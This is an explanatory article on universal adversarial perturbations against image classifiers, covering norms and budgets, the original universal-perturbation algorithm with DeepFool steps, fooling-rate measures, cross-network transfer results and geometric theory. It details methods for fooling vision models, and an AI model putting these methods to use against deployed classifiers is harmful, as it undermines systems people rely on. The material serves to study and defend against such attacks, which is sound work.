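# Universal adversarial perturbations in single-stage classifiers, their explainable variants, and what carries over to hierarchical classifiers

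## What are classifiers, perturbations and attribution maps?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns each picture to one of a list of classes. A universal adversarial perturbation is one small, fixed change to the pixels that makes such a classifier change its answer on most pictures. In 2013, two groups independently published effective ways to fool a classifier on single images, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Three years later, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) introduced the universal kind in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. They computed one pattern per network, faint enough that a person hardly sees it, and added it to 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes.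 This changed between 78% and 94% of the predicted labels, depending on the network.

Some later researchers have linked such perturbations to explanations of which parts of an input influence a network's output. That work has covered only single-stage classifiers, which choose the final label in one step. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (Heidarizadeh, Hatfield and colleagues, 2025) says that researchers have given little attention to classifiers that decide in steps, from a broad category to a narrow one.

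### Images, scores and decision boundaries

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel for a greyscale image and three (red, green and blue) for a colour image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, which can be treated as a vector, or a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Some papers use values from 0 to 255 and others divide them by 255 to get values from 0 to 1, so the same perturbation size can appear as 10 in one paper and 10/255 in another.

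The network computes one score for each class from the vector x, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Many networks then pass the scores through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to one. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the label stays the same.

A toy case makes the geometry visible. Take an image of three grey pixels, x = (100, 150, 200), and a classifier with two classes:

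- cat score = 2 × first pixel + 2 × third pixel − 405
- dog score = second pixel

The cat score is 195 and the dog score is 150, so the label is "cat". The decision boundary is the set of images for which the two scores are equal. Here it is a plane, because both scores are weighted sums. In a deep network, the boundaries are curved and lie wherever the two highest class scores are equal.

### Perturbations, norms and budgets

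A per-image perturbation is computed for one particular image. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines it as the smallest change that alters the predicted label, which is the shortest path from the image to the nearest boundary. For weighted sums, the distance to the boundary is exactly the gap between the two scores divided by the length of the difference between their weights. In the toy case, the gap is 45 and the difference in weights is (2, −1, 2), which has length 3, so the distance is 15. The perturbation that reaches the boundary is (−10, +5, −10). It turns the image into (90, 155, 190), where both scores are 155, and a slightly larger perturbation in the same direction changes the label to "dog". For a deep network, DeepFool replaces the curved boundary with a flat approximation, steps towards it, and repeats until the label changes.

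Which perturbation is smallest depends on how we measure size. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes; for (−10, +5, −10) it is 15. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, here 10. The smallest perturbation under the ℓ∞ norm is (−9, +9, −9), which also reaches a tie, at 159 each, but changes no value by more than 9. Its ℓ2 norm is about 15.6, slightly larger than 15. Both are ℓp norms, which are calculated by raising the absolute changes to the power p, adding them up and taking the p-th root; ℓ∞ is the limit as p grows. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also use ℓ0, the number of pixels altered, and concede that no such measure matches human perception perfectly.

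A perturbation budget is an upper limit on the norm. With an ℓ∞ budget of 10, an attacker may change every pixel's value by up to 10 in either direction. In the toy case, the perturbation (−10, +10, −10) uses the whole budget and gives "dog" a lead of 160 to 155.

With norms in hand, the universal perturbation has an exact definition. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues look for one vector v that meets two conditions:

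- the norm of v is at most ξ, the budget;
- for images x drawn at random from the kind in question, the label of x + v differs from the label of x with probability at least 1 − δ.

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) limits the perturbation's norm, ξ, to 2,000 for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ∞, on the 0–255 pixel scale. The average image in its test set has norms of about 50,000 and 250, so each limit is 4% of the corresponding image norm. But the two limits are not interchangeable, because changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 10 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 3,900, nearly twice the ℓ2 limit. Most later work uses the ℓ∞ limit of 10/255, which *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) gives as the most common choice.

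The universal budget of 4% is roughly fifteen to twenty times the size of the per-image perturbations that DeepFool found on ImageNet, which had an average ℓ2 norm of 0.27% of the image's for the network CaffeNet and 0.19% for GoogLeNet. The comparison is loose, since nobody chose 4% as the smallest budget that would work, but a pattern that must work on images it wasn't fitted to presumably needs to be larger.

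*A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) separates per-image methods that minimize the perturbation, such as DeepFool, from those that fix a budget and cause as much error as possible within it. The simplest fixed-budget method is the fast gradient sign method. It determines whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the classifier's error, then moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction. The toy perturbation (−10, +10, −10) has this form. Projected gradient descent, a stronger method, starts from random noise and takes many small steps, bringing the result back within the budget after each one. Most algorithms for universal perturbations are based on one of these per-image methods.

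### What the attacker knows and wants

All the computations so far require access to the network's inner workings. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Few real attackers know that much, but assuming they do tests a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit images and see the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the learned weights.

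Papers on universal perturbations often use "black-box" in a narrower sense, to describe a test of cross-model transfer. The researchers compute the perturbation on a network they have full access to, then add it to images that go to a different network. The same perturbation can therefore be white-box for the first network and black-box for the second. Universal perturbations also have a practical advantage over per-image attacks, which must solve a new optimisation problem for every picture. An attacker needs access to a network only to compute the universal perturbation, and can then attack each new picture with one addition.

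An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a class the attacker chose beforehand. Carlini and Wagner regard untargeted attacks as strictly weaker, because anyone who can steer an image into any chosen class can also get it mislabelled. They count a label as wrong if it differs from the correct one, whereas universal perturbations are defined by whether they change the network's original predictions, correct or not.

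### Fooling rate, loss of accuracy and targeted success

That ambiguity matters when papers report percentages. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes. Loss of accuracy is the share of correct answers before the perturbation minus the share afterwards. Targeted success is the share of images that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Ten invented images, with "owl" as the target, show how much the three measures can differ.

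| Image | True class | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | owl |
| 2 | cat | cat | owl |
| 3 | dog | dog | owl |
| 4 | dog | dog | fox |
| 5 | fox | fox | dog |
| 6 | fox | fox | fox |
| 7 | owl | owl | owl |
| 8 | cat | dog | cat |
| 9 | dog | fox | owl |
| 10 | fox | cat | dog |

Eight of the ten labels change, so the fooling rate is 80%. Correct answers drop from seven to three, so accuracy falls by 40 percentage points. Five images end up labelled "owl", the target class, which makes the targeted success rate 50%.

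Images 8, 9 and 10 explain the gap between the fooling rate of 80% and the accuracy loss of 40 points. The network misclassified all three even without the perturbation. The perturbation changes one wrong label to another in images 9 and 10 and corrects the label in image 8, but all three changes count towards the fooling rate. The fooling rate can therefore never be lower than the loss of accuracy, and for a weak classifier it can be far higher. In the DeepFool experiments, for example, CaffeNet had an error rate of 42.6% on ImageNet without any perturbation. Its fooling rate under a universal perturbation reached 93.3%, but its accuracy cannot have fallen by more than 57.4 points, because it started at 57.4%. Some papers count wrong answers instead, and by that measure an attacker who adds nothing to CaffeNet's images already scores 42.6%.

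Targeted success can also be measured in different ways. Zhang and colleagues' formula counts every image, including image 7, a real owl that was classified as "owl" both with and without the perturbation. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) leaves such images out, which makes the result four out of nine, or 44%. Leaving them out changes the figure by at most 0.1 percentage points when there are 1,000 equally common classes, but by up to 10 percentage points when there are ten.

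Papers mix these measures up, sometimes within a page. *Single-Class Target-Specific Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2023) describes the fooling ratio as the proportion of images whose labels change, then in the next sentence ties it to misclassification into the target category. Heidarizadeh and colleagues define it by changed labels, but their printed algorithm compares the predicted label with the true one. The paper that introduced universal perturbations lists δ in its algorithm as the "desired accuracy", although the procedure stops when the fooling rate reaches 1 − δ. These inconsistencies don't make the results wrong, but percentages from different papers may not be comparable.

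The fooling rate also doesn't measure how wrong the new label is. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) gives the example of a mixing bowl, where an attack that changes the label to "viaduct" counts the same as one that changes it to something bowl-like.

### Attribution maps

An attribution map gives each pixel a number for its importance to the network's score for one class. The simplest map is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when each pixel changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a classifier whose scores are weighted sums of the pixels, so the weights themselves are the map. For "cat" in the toy classifier, the map is (2, 0, 2), so only the outer pixels matter.

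Near any given image, a deep network's score is approximately a weighted sum of the pixel values. The gradient gives the weights, which differ from image to image. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes them all at once. Simonyan and colleagues then take the absolute value of each weight and, for colour images, keep the largest of each pixel's three values. A bright spot on the map marks a pixel where a small change would raise or lower the score a lot.

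A perturbation need not fall on the bright pixels of a gradient map, even though many attacks use the same gradients. The cat map is zero at the middle pixel, but the shortest perturbation that changes the label to "dog" raises that pixel by 5, because this increases the dog score. The label depends on the difference between the two scores, and the map covers only the raw cat score. A map of the softmax probability for "cat" would be proportional to (2, −1, 2), so it would include the middle pixel. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on these methods, allows either choice, so two "gradient maps" of the same image can differ and both be valid. Gradients also describe only the effect of tiny changes, and changing every pixel by up to 10 may move the image to where the gradients are different.

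Gradient maps of real networks tend to look speckled. *SmoothGrad* (2017) calls the match between these maps and the regions a person would pick out "rough at best". Several other methods aim to improve on them, including Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation. Grad-CAM, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes it, uses the coarser feature maps deep inside the network. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps together and keeps only the positive part. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes a class's score backwards through the layers to the pixels.

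### Hierarchical classifiers

The classifiers described so far choose the highest-scoring class from a single list. A hierarchical classifier, also called coarse-to-fine, chooses in stages. In the notation of Heidarizadeh and colleagues, a coarse classifier C(x) first returns i, the highest-scoring of M broad categories. Each broad category has its own fine classifier, and the coarse label determines which one is used. If C(x) = i, the final label is Fⁱ(x), the highest-scoring of the narrow classes inside category i.

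Their own system has eight broad categories: fish, bird, reptile, clothes, food, vehicle, electrical device and dog. Given a photograph of a bunting, a small songbird, the coarse stage outputs "bird". The fine classifier for birds then scores only kinds of bird, and "bunting" scores higher than "jay". A perturbation can cause an error at either stage. It can raise the score for "jay" above the score for "bunting" while the coarse label stays "bird", or it can change the coarse label to "vehicle", which sends the image to a fine classifier that has no "bunting" label.

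Anyone reporting a fooling rate for a hierarchical classifier has to specify whether it counts changes to the coarse label or the final label. Each narrow class belongs to only one category, so a change in the coarse label always changes the final label. The final label can also change while the coarse label stays the same, so its fooling rate is at least as high.

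## How was the first universal perturbation found?

It is easy to find one pattern that fools a linear classifier on many images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s using a single weighted sum of the pixels. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Because the weights are the same for every image, so is the pattern. The attacker adds it to images of one digit and subtracts it from images of the other. With ε at 0.25, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Such small changes have a large effect because they add up across the image, shifting the weighted sum by ε times the average weight size times the number of pixels.

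A deep network's gradient differs from image to image, so a pattern that fools it on one photograph has no obvious reason to work on another. Researchers knew that a perturbation made for one image often fools a second network on the same image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues asked whether a single perturbation could work across natural images in general, in a paper posted in 2016 and published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2017.

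### What counts as a solution

Under the definition, a solution is any vector v that has norm at most ξ and changes the network's label for a natural image with probability at least 1 − δ. Nobody can check that probability on all natural images, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate it as the share of labels that change in a sample X of m images. Neither condition uses the true labels, so the attacker needs only images and access to the network. A solution doesn't have to be the smallest possible vector or have the highest fooling rate possible within the norm limit.

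### The algorithm

The procedure builds v up from nothing, one image at a time:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next image xᵢ in the sample. If v already changes its label, leave v alone and go on to the next image.
3. Otherwise, find the shortest extra step Δv that carries xᵢ + v across a decision boundary, and add it to v.
4. If v now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest vector that doesn't. This is called projection.
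5. After the last image, compute the fooling rate on the whole sample. If it is below 1 − δ, go through the images again, keeping the current v.

Under an ℓ2 budget, projection shortens the vector without changing its direction. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it clips each entry separately, so with a limit of 10 the vector (14, −3, 6) becomes (10, −3, 6), which points in a slightly different direction. The step in line 3 is the shortest in the ℓ2 sense under either budget.

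*Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) prints the procedure with the test in line 2 reversed, presumably by mistake. As printed, it would add steps only for the images that v already fools, so anyone implementing the procedure from a secondary source should check that line.

### The DeepFool step

The work is in line 3, which uses DeepFool. Suppose there are two classes and the network gives one label when f(x) = w·x + b is positive and the other when it is negative. The boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0. Any step can be split into a part along w and a part at right angles to w, and the second part doesn't change f at all, so the shortest step must lie along w. Moving by t·w changes f by t‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Setting f(x) + t‖w‖² to zero gives t = −f(x)/‖w‖², and the step is

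r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

For the toy cat-and-dog classifier, this gives −(45/9) × (2, −1, 2) = (−10, +5, −10), as before.

With more than two classes, DeepFool computes the distance to the boundary with each rival class and steps towards the nearest. This distance is the gap between the two classes' scores divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. The nearest class may therefore not be the one with the second-highest score. For example, if the second-highest class trails by 10 points and the weight difference has length 2, its boundary is 5 away, but a class that trails by 12 points with a weight difference of length 4 is only 3 away.

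For a deep network, DeepFool uses the gradients at the current point in place of a linear classifier's weights and recomputes them after every step. The steps often converge to a point on the boundary itself, so in their experiments Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiplied the total perturbation by 1.02 to push the image across. They also note that the method is greedy, taking the step that looks best each time, so it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, although the ones it finds are very small in practice. The "minimal" step in the universal algorithm is minimal according to this approximation.

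### A worked example

Three images and a perturbation with only two entries, v = (v₁, v₂), are enough to show how the procedure behaves. Suppose that

- image A changes label if v₁ is at least 1
- image B changes label if v₂ is at least 1
- image C changes label if v₁ + v₂ is at least 1.6

The algorithm visits A, B and C in that order. At A, the shortest step is (1, 0). This does not help at B, where the shortest step is (0, 1), so v becomes (1, 1), with length about 1.41. The ℓ2 budget determines what happens next.

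| | Budget 1.5 | Budget 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| v after image A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| v after image B, before projection | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| v after projection | (1, 1) | (0.85, 0.85) |
| Images with a changed label | A, B and C | C only |

With the larger budget, one pass is enough. C needs no step because v₁ + v₂ is already 2. With the smaller budget, projection shrinks both entries below 1, so A and B are no longer fooled. The sum is still 1.7, which is enough to change C's label, so the fooling rate is one in three. Yet the vector (1, 0.66), whose length of 1.198 is within the budget, fools both A and C.

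Further passes don't find that vector. Each time the algorithm returns to A, it raises v₁ to 1, and projection reduces it again. The same then happens to v₂ at B. The vector ends up alternating between roughly (0.89, 0.80) and (0.80, 0.89), both of which fool only C. Visiting the images in another order doesn't help here either. If the attacker had asked for a fooling rate of two thirds, the loop would run forever, although a suitable vector exists. More generally, Shafahi and colleagues point out that the outer loop isn't guaranteed to converge. In practice, one limits the number of passes or stops when the fooling rate no longer rises, as Dai and Shu did in their tests for *Fast-UAP* (2019).

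Dai and Shu identify another weakness in how the steps add up. The squared length of the sum of two vectors a and b is ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + 2‖a‖‖b‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. In the example, the steps for A and B are at right angles, so two steps of length 1 give a vector of length 1.41 instead of 2. If the steps point in nearly opposite directions, they largely cancel. The method picks the shortest step for each image regardless of where v already points, so v can shrink from one image to the next and grow slowly overall.

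To fix this, they pick a step that changes the label and points in roughly the same direction as v, even if a shorter step would also change the label. The original algorithm took about 5,100 seconds to reach a 60% fooling rate on the network DenseNet-121, while theirs took about 1,500. Their perturbations also had higher fooling rates, but they do not establish why.

The original procedure is slow because it runs DeepFool's inner loop separately for each image that v doesn't yet fool. In *Fast Feature Fool*, Mopuri and Garg (2017) timed the released code with 10,000 images on a Titan X graphics card. It took 58 minutes for VGG-F, 66 minutes for CaffeNet and 3 hours 50 minutes for GoogLeNet. Each perturbation only has to be computed once, but the time matters to anyone who needs many of them, for instance to train a network against them. Shafahi and colleagues replaced the DeepFool loop with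 one gradient step per batch of images and reported a thirteenfold speed-up.

### The test on ImageNet

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked six networks trained on ImageNet. For each network, they computed v from 10,000 training images, about ten per class, and measured the fooling rate on the 50,000 validation images, which the algorithm had not used. They ran the experiment once under each of the two budgets.

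| Network | Fooling rate, ℓ∞ budget 10 | Fooling rate, ℓ2 budget 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |

The fooling rates on the 10,000 images used to compute each perturbation were within 2.4 percentage points of these. This is the main evidence that the perturbations are universal as defined, because a pattern that had merely fitted its own sample would have done much worse on new images. Size alone doesn't explain the result, because random vectors with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 changed only about 10% of CaffeNet's labels.

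Which networks look weak depends on the norm, so the ℓ∞ column alone doesn't rank the networks by robustness. VGG-16 is among the hardest to fool under the ℓ∞ budget and the easiest under the ℓ2 budget. The ℓ∞ budget allows a vector with nearly twice the ℓ2 length, yet four of the six networks were easier to fool under the ℓ2 budget. Part of the reason may be that clipping the vector to fit the ℓ∞ budget changes the direction the algorithm had built up, whereas shortening it to fit the ℓ2 budget doesn't, though the paper doesn't test this.

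The ℓ∞ budget also allows a fairer comparison with per-image attacks than DeepFool's ℓ2 figures do. According to Shafahi and colleagues, a per-image perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 2, one-fifth of the universal budget of 10, is often enough to considerably damage an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also show twelve perturbed photographs, four taken with a mobile phone, and the new labels GoogLeNet gave them. It labelled two of the twelve "Indian elephant", two "African grey" (a parrot) and two "macaw". These repeated labels were an early sign of the dominant labels that later work tried to explain.

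### How many images does the attacker need?

For GoogLeNet, the researchers repeated the computation with smaller samples. A perturbation computed from only 500 images still fooled the network on more than 30% of the validation set, even though those images covered at most half of the 1,000 classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute this, and the existence of universal perturbations in general, partly to similarities between the decision boundaries around different images.

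Mopuri and Garg ran the same kind of test on three networks, with samples of 500 to 10,000 images, and found that the fooling rate rose with every increase in sample size. They consider this a weakness and call the fooling rate "directly proportional" to the amount of data, which overstates the relationship. GoogLeNet's fooling rate less than tripled, from somewhat over 30% to 78.9%, while the sample grew twentyfold, so the first few hundred images contribute disproportionately to the fooling rate.

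The kind of image matters as well as the number. Mopuri and Garg also ran the original algorithm on ImageNet networks using pictures from Places-205, a collection of scenes such as rooms and landscapes. For CaffeNet, the resulting fooling rate on ImageNet images was 73.1%, about 20 points lower than when the algorithm used ImageNet pictures. For GoogLeNet it was 28.2%, about the same as with 500 ImageNet pictures. An attacker without images similar to the training data would therefore have had more success against some networks than others.

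### One network has many universal perturbations

The order in which the algorithm visits the images affects the result, because the first few steps set the direction of v and later images contribute only if v doesn't already make the network misclassify them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the sample five ways and got five different perturbations for GoogLeNet. They compared each pair using the normalized inner product, the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine never exceeded 0.1, so the angle between any two perturbations was at least 84 degrees.

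The perturbations are nearly orthogonal, but they can still be related. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in absolute value, so a pair close to the limit of 0.1 would be far more alike than expected by chance. The five patterns also look similar. The test does show that a network has no single weak direction that a defender could find and block. For instance, retraining VGG-F on images with ten of its universal perturbations left it vulnerable to a newly computed one.

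### Does the perturbation work on other networks?

To measure cross-model transfer, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added each network's perturbation to the validation images and had all six networks classify them. In the table, each row is the network they computed the perturbation for, and each column is the network that classified the images. All the perturbations have an ℓ∞ norm of at most 10. The rows are sorted by average transfer, from best to worst.

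| Computed for | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | VGG-F | CaffeNet | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.1% | 63.4% | 55.8% | 63.4% | 56.5% |
| VGG-19 | 73.5% | 77.8% | 64.0% | 57.2% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| VGG-F | 42.1% | 42.1% | 93.7% | 71.8% | 47.4% | 48.4% |
| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 39.9% | 74.0% | 93.3% | 48.0% | 47.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0% | 45.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% | 84.0% | 50.5% |
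| GoogLeNet | 39.2% | 39.8% | 46.2% | 43.8% | 45.5% | 78.9% |

The diagonal repeats the white-box fooling rates, which average 84%. The other thirty entries average 52%, so a perturbation typically loses nearly two fifths of its effect when applied to another network. The loss is smallest between networks of similar design. A perturbation computed for either VGG-16 or VGG-19, two depths of the same architecture, fools the other on about 73% of images. The VGG-F perturbation fools CaffeNet on 71.8% of images, but VGG-16 and VGG-19 on only 42.1% each, despite the shared name.

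How well a perturbation transfers also depends on the network it was computed on. VGG-19's perturbation fools every other network on more than 53% of images, while GoogLeNet's fools the others on only 39% to 46%. The paper cites VGG-19 as its example of good transfer, although VGG-16's perturbation does slightly better, with a minimum of 55.8%. A high fooling rate on the original network does not predict good transfer. The VGG-16 and VGG-19 perturbations have the lowest fooling rates on their own networks and transfer best, while VGG-F's has the highest and transfers only moderately well.

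From these numbers, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that adding VGG-19's perturbation will probably fool an unknown network. "Probably" is a strong word for a rate that can be as low as 53.6%, and the claim covers only networks like those in the table, which all learned the same 1,000 classes from the same photographs.

Dai and Shu later ran the original algorithm on seven networks, including three from the 2017 table, with the same number of images and the same ℓ∞ budget of 10. When they tested each perturbation on the network it was computed for, the fooling rates were nearly the same as before for VGG-16 (77.3%) and VGG-19 (76.1%), but higher for GoogLeNet (87.0%, up from 78.9%). Perturbations computed for the two VGG networks again transferred best to other networks, and those for GoogLeNet transferred worst.

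The transfer rates themselves were less stable. In Dai and Shu's run, VGG-19's perturbation fooled the other networks on 41% to 70% of images, and GoogLeNet's on 17% to 23%. The choice of test networks explains only some of the difference from the 2017 results, because GoogLeNet's perturbation fooled VGG-16 on 39.2% of images in 2017 and on 20.7% in the re-run. The re-run may have used differently trained copies of the networks or a different stopping point. A transfer rate for this algorithm can differ by about a factor of two between laboratories, even with the same pair of architectures and the same budget.

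## Why does one perturbation work on most images?

The original algorithm finds universal perturbations but doesn't show why they exist. The usual explanation is geometric. The shortest path from an image to a decision boundary meets the boundary at a right angle. The direction of this path, called the normal, is the direction the boundary faces near the image. If the normals near different images pointed in unrelated directions, a vector that moved one image across its boundary would affect other images no more than random noise of the same length. So a small vector can work on most images only if the boundaries near them have something in common.

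### From two classes to a deep network

A linear classifier with two classes has one flat boundary, so all its normals are parallel. In the toy cat-and-dog classifier, the perturbation (−10, +5, −10) cuts the cat score's lead over the dog score by 45 for every image. Any cat image with a lead below 45 is then labelled "dog". An image already labelled "dog" keeps its label and moves further from the boundary.

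*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a universal direction from a universal vector. With a universal direction, either adding or subtracting the same perturbation changes the label of most images. A universal vector has to work by addition alone. For a linear classifier with two equally common classes, some direction fools the classifier on every image, but no vector fools it on more than half.

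With more classes, the limit of one half disappears. Adding v to an image still changes each class's score by a fixed amount, so if v is long enough, every image is assigned to the class whose score rises most. With 1,000 equally common classes, that changes 99.9% of the labels. The remaining question is how short v can be. The boundary between classes i and j has the normal wᵢ − wⱼ, the difference between their weight vectors. For L classes, these differences span only L − 1 dimensions, or 999 of the 150,528 dimensions of a colour image for ImageNet.

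In a deep network, the normals to the decision boundary vary from image to image, even between the same two classes, and there is no obvious reason they should span only a few dimensions.

### How long would random noise have to be?

A random vector of length ρ in d dimensions typically has a component of only about ρ/√d along any given direction. Random noise therefore needs a length of about √d × r to cross a boundary at distance r. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put this length at about 20,000 for most ImageNet images. With d = 150,528, √d is about 388, so the distance to the nearest boundary would be roughly 50. The universal perturbation, with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, is then about 40 times as long as a per-image perturbation and a tenth as long as the noise.

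The figure of 50 is lower than DeepFool's average for CaffeNet, which is about 135. Using that average, the universal perturbation is only 15 times as long as a per-image one, and random noise would have to be 26 times as long as the universal one. The two figures may differ because a few images far from any boundary raise the average, while the estimate of 20,000 describes most images. Either way, the universal perturbation is much longer than one made for a single image and much shorter than random noise that would fool the classifier.

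A random vector with a norm of 2,000 moves an image only about 5 units along the normal to the nearest decision boundary. It changes 10% of CaffeNet's labels, presumably for images that were already very close to a boundary.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried several other vectors on CaffeNet, scaled to the same range of norms, including a perturbation made for one randomly chosen image, the sum of the per-image perturbations for the whole sample, and the average ImageNet image. All of them fooled the network much less often than the universal perturbation. Adding up each image's shortest path to the decision boundary is evidently not enough, even though the algorithm that computes the universal perturbation also builds it from short steps to the boundary.

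### Comparing the normals near many images

To see whether the normals are related, the researchers computed a per-image perturbation r(x) for each of n validation images, divided it by its length and made the results the columns of a matrix N:

N = [ r(x₁)/‖r(x₁)‖ … r(xₙ)/‖r(xₙ)‖ ]

The singular values of N measure how much its columns concentrate in a few directions. Each direction has a sum of the columns' squared components along it, and the first singular value is the square root of the largest such sum. The second is defined the same way, but only over directions perpendicular to the first direction, and so on. Every column has length 1, so the squared singular values add up to n.

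Suppose three images have the normals (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Their squared components add up to 2.28 along the horizontal axis and 0.72 along the vertical, so the singular values are about 1.51 and 0.85. The normals mostly share the horizontal direction. If each image is 1 unit from a flat boundary, the single vector (1.25, 0) is just long enough to bring all three to their boundaries.

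For a two-class linear classifier, N has only one nonzero singular value. The singular values decline slowly when the normals are drawn at random, but CaffeNet's declined quickly, which suggests that most of its normals lie near a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image space. The researchers then drew a random vector from the span of the first 100 singular vectors and added it to images they had not used to compute those singular vectors.

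| Vector with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 | Fooling rate on CaffeNet |
|---|---|
| Random, from the whole image space | 10% |
| Random, from the span of the first 100 singular vectors | 38% |
| Universal perturbation from the algorithm | 85% |

A random vector of this length confined to a 100-dimensional subspace has a typical component of 200 along any given direction in that subspace, compared with 5 in the whole space. A component of 200 is enough to cross a boundary 50 or even 135 units away, if the boundary's normal lies in the subspace and the component has the right sign.

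Singular values don't depend on that sign. In the example with three images, replacing the third normal with its opposite, (−0.8, 0.6), leaves both singular values unchanged, but the vector (1.25, 0) now pushes the third image away from its boundary. The fast decline in CaffeNet's singular values is therefore evidence for universal directions, but it doesn't establish that one vector can move most images toward their boundaries. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the gap between 38% and 85% to the algorithm choosing a specific direction within the subspace, and they claim only that the subspace is part of the explanation.

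The idea also applies beyond images. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) attacks neural networks that decode noisy transmitted messages. One of its methods computes a gradient for each sample signal, then computes a universal direction from the gradients' second-moment matrix. This is nearly the same as finding the singular vectors of N, with gradients in place of unit normals.

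### A theorem for flat boundaries

In the later analysis, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. They measure lengths in units of the distance from an image to its boundary, so every r(x) has length 1. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- There is a subspace S of m dimensions that contains most of each normal. The part of r(x) inside S has length at least 1 − τ for almost every image.
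- The boundary near almost every image is flat enough that, if a vector v has a component of at least 1 along r(x) in either direction, adding or subtracting v changes the label. This has to hold for vectors up to length ρ = √(em) / (δ(1 − τ)), where e is about 2.718.

Then some vector of length at most ρ changes the label of at least a fraction 1 − δ of images when the attacker either adds or subtracts it. The proof shows that a vector v drawn at random from S reaches the boundary of any given image with probability at least 1 − δ. The average fooling rate over all such vectors is therefore at least 1 − δ, so at least one vector must achieve that rate.

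The required length grows with √m, while for random noise it grows with √d. For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, √m is about 32 and √d is 388. But the guarantee overestimates the length needed. Even with m = 100, τ = 0 and a fooling rate of 80%, ρ is 82 times the distance to the boundary, while the real perturbation only has to be 15 to 40 times that distance.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also report that, in deep networks, the subspace containing the normals typically has more dimensions than there are classes, so the bound is too large to explain how vulnerable these networks are. The theorem also guarantees only a universal direction, which may have to be added to some images and subtracted from others, whereas the algorithm finds vectors that only need to be added.

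### Curved boundaries

The second model lets the boundary curve. A boundary has positive curvature if it bends around the image, as the wall of a round room bends around a person standing near it. Someone who walks parallel to a flat wall never reaches it. But in a round room with a radius of R metres, someone who starts 1 metre from the wall and walks at right angles to the shortest path reaches the wall after √(2R − 1) metres, which is about 10 metres if R is 50. Walking in the opposite direction takes the same distance, so the sign of the vector no longer matters.

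The second theorem assumes a subspace S of m dimensions with this property. For almost every image, a random direction v in S has probability at least 1 − β of being one along which the boundary curves around the image with curvature at least κ. More exactly, the condition applies to the slice of the boundary in the plane through r(x) and v, which has to stay inside a disc whose radius shrinks as κ grows. Then there is a universal vector with a fooling rate of at least 1 − δ − β and a length of at most

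ρ = κ^(−1/2) + κ^(−1) × √(2 log(2/δ) / m)

With the illustrative values κ = 0.01, m = 100 and δ = 0.1, ρ is about 34 times the distance to the boundary. More dimensions lower the bound in the curved model, whereas they raised it in the flat theorem. In a larger subspace, a random direction is more likely to be nearly at right angles to any given normal, so it's less likely to lead strongly away from the boundary. The inequality in the printed definition of the curved model is the wrong way round, so implementations should follow the proof.

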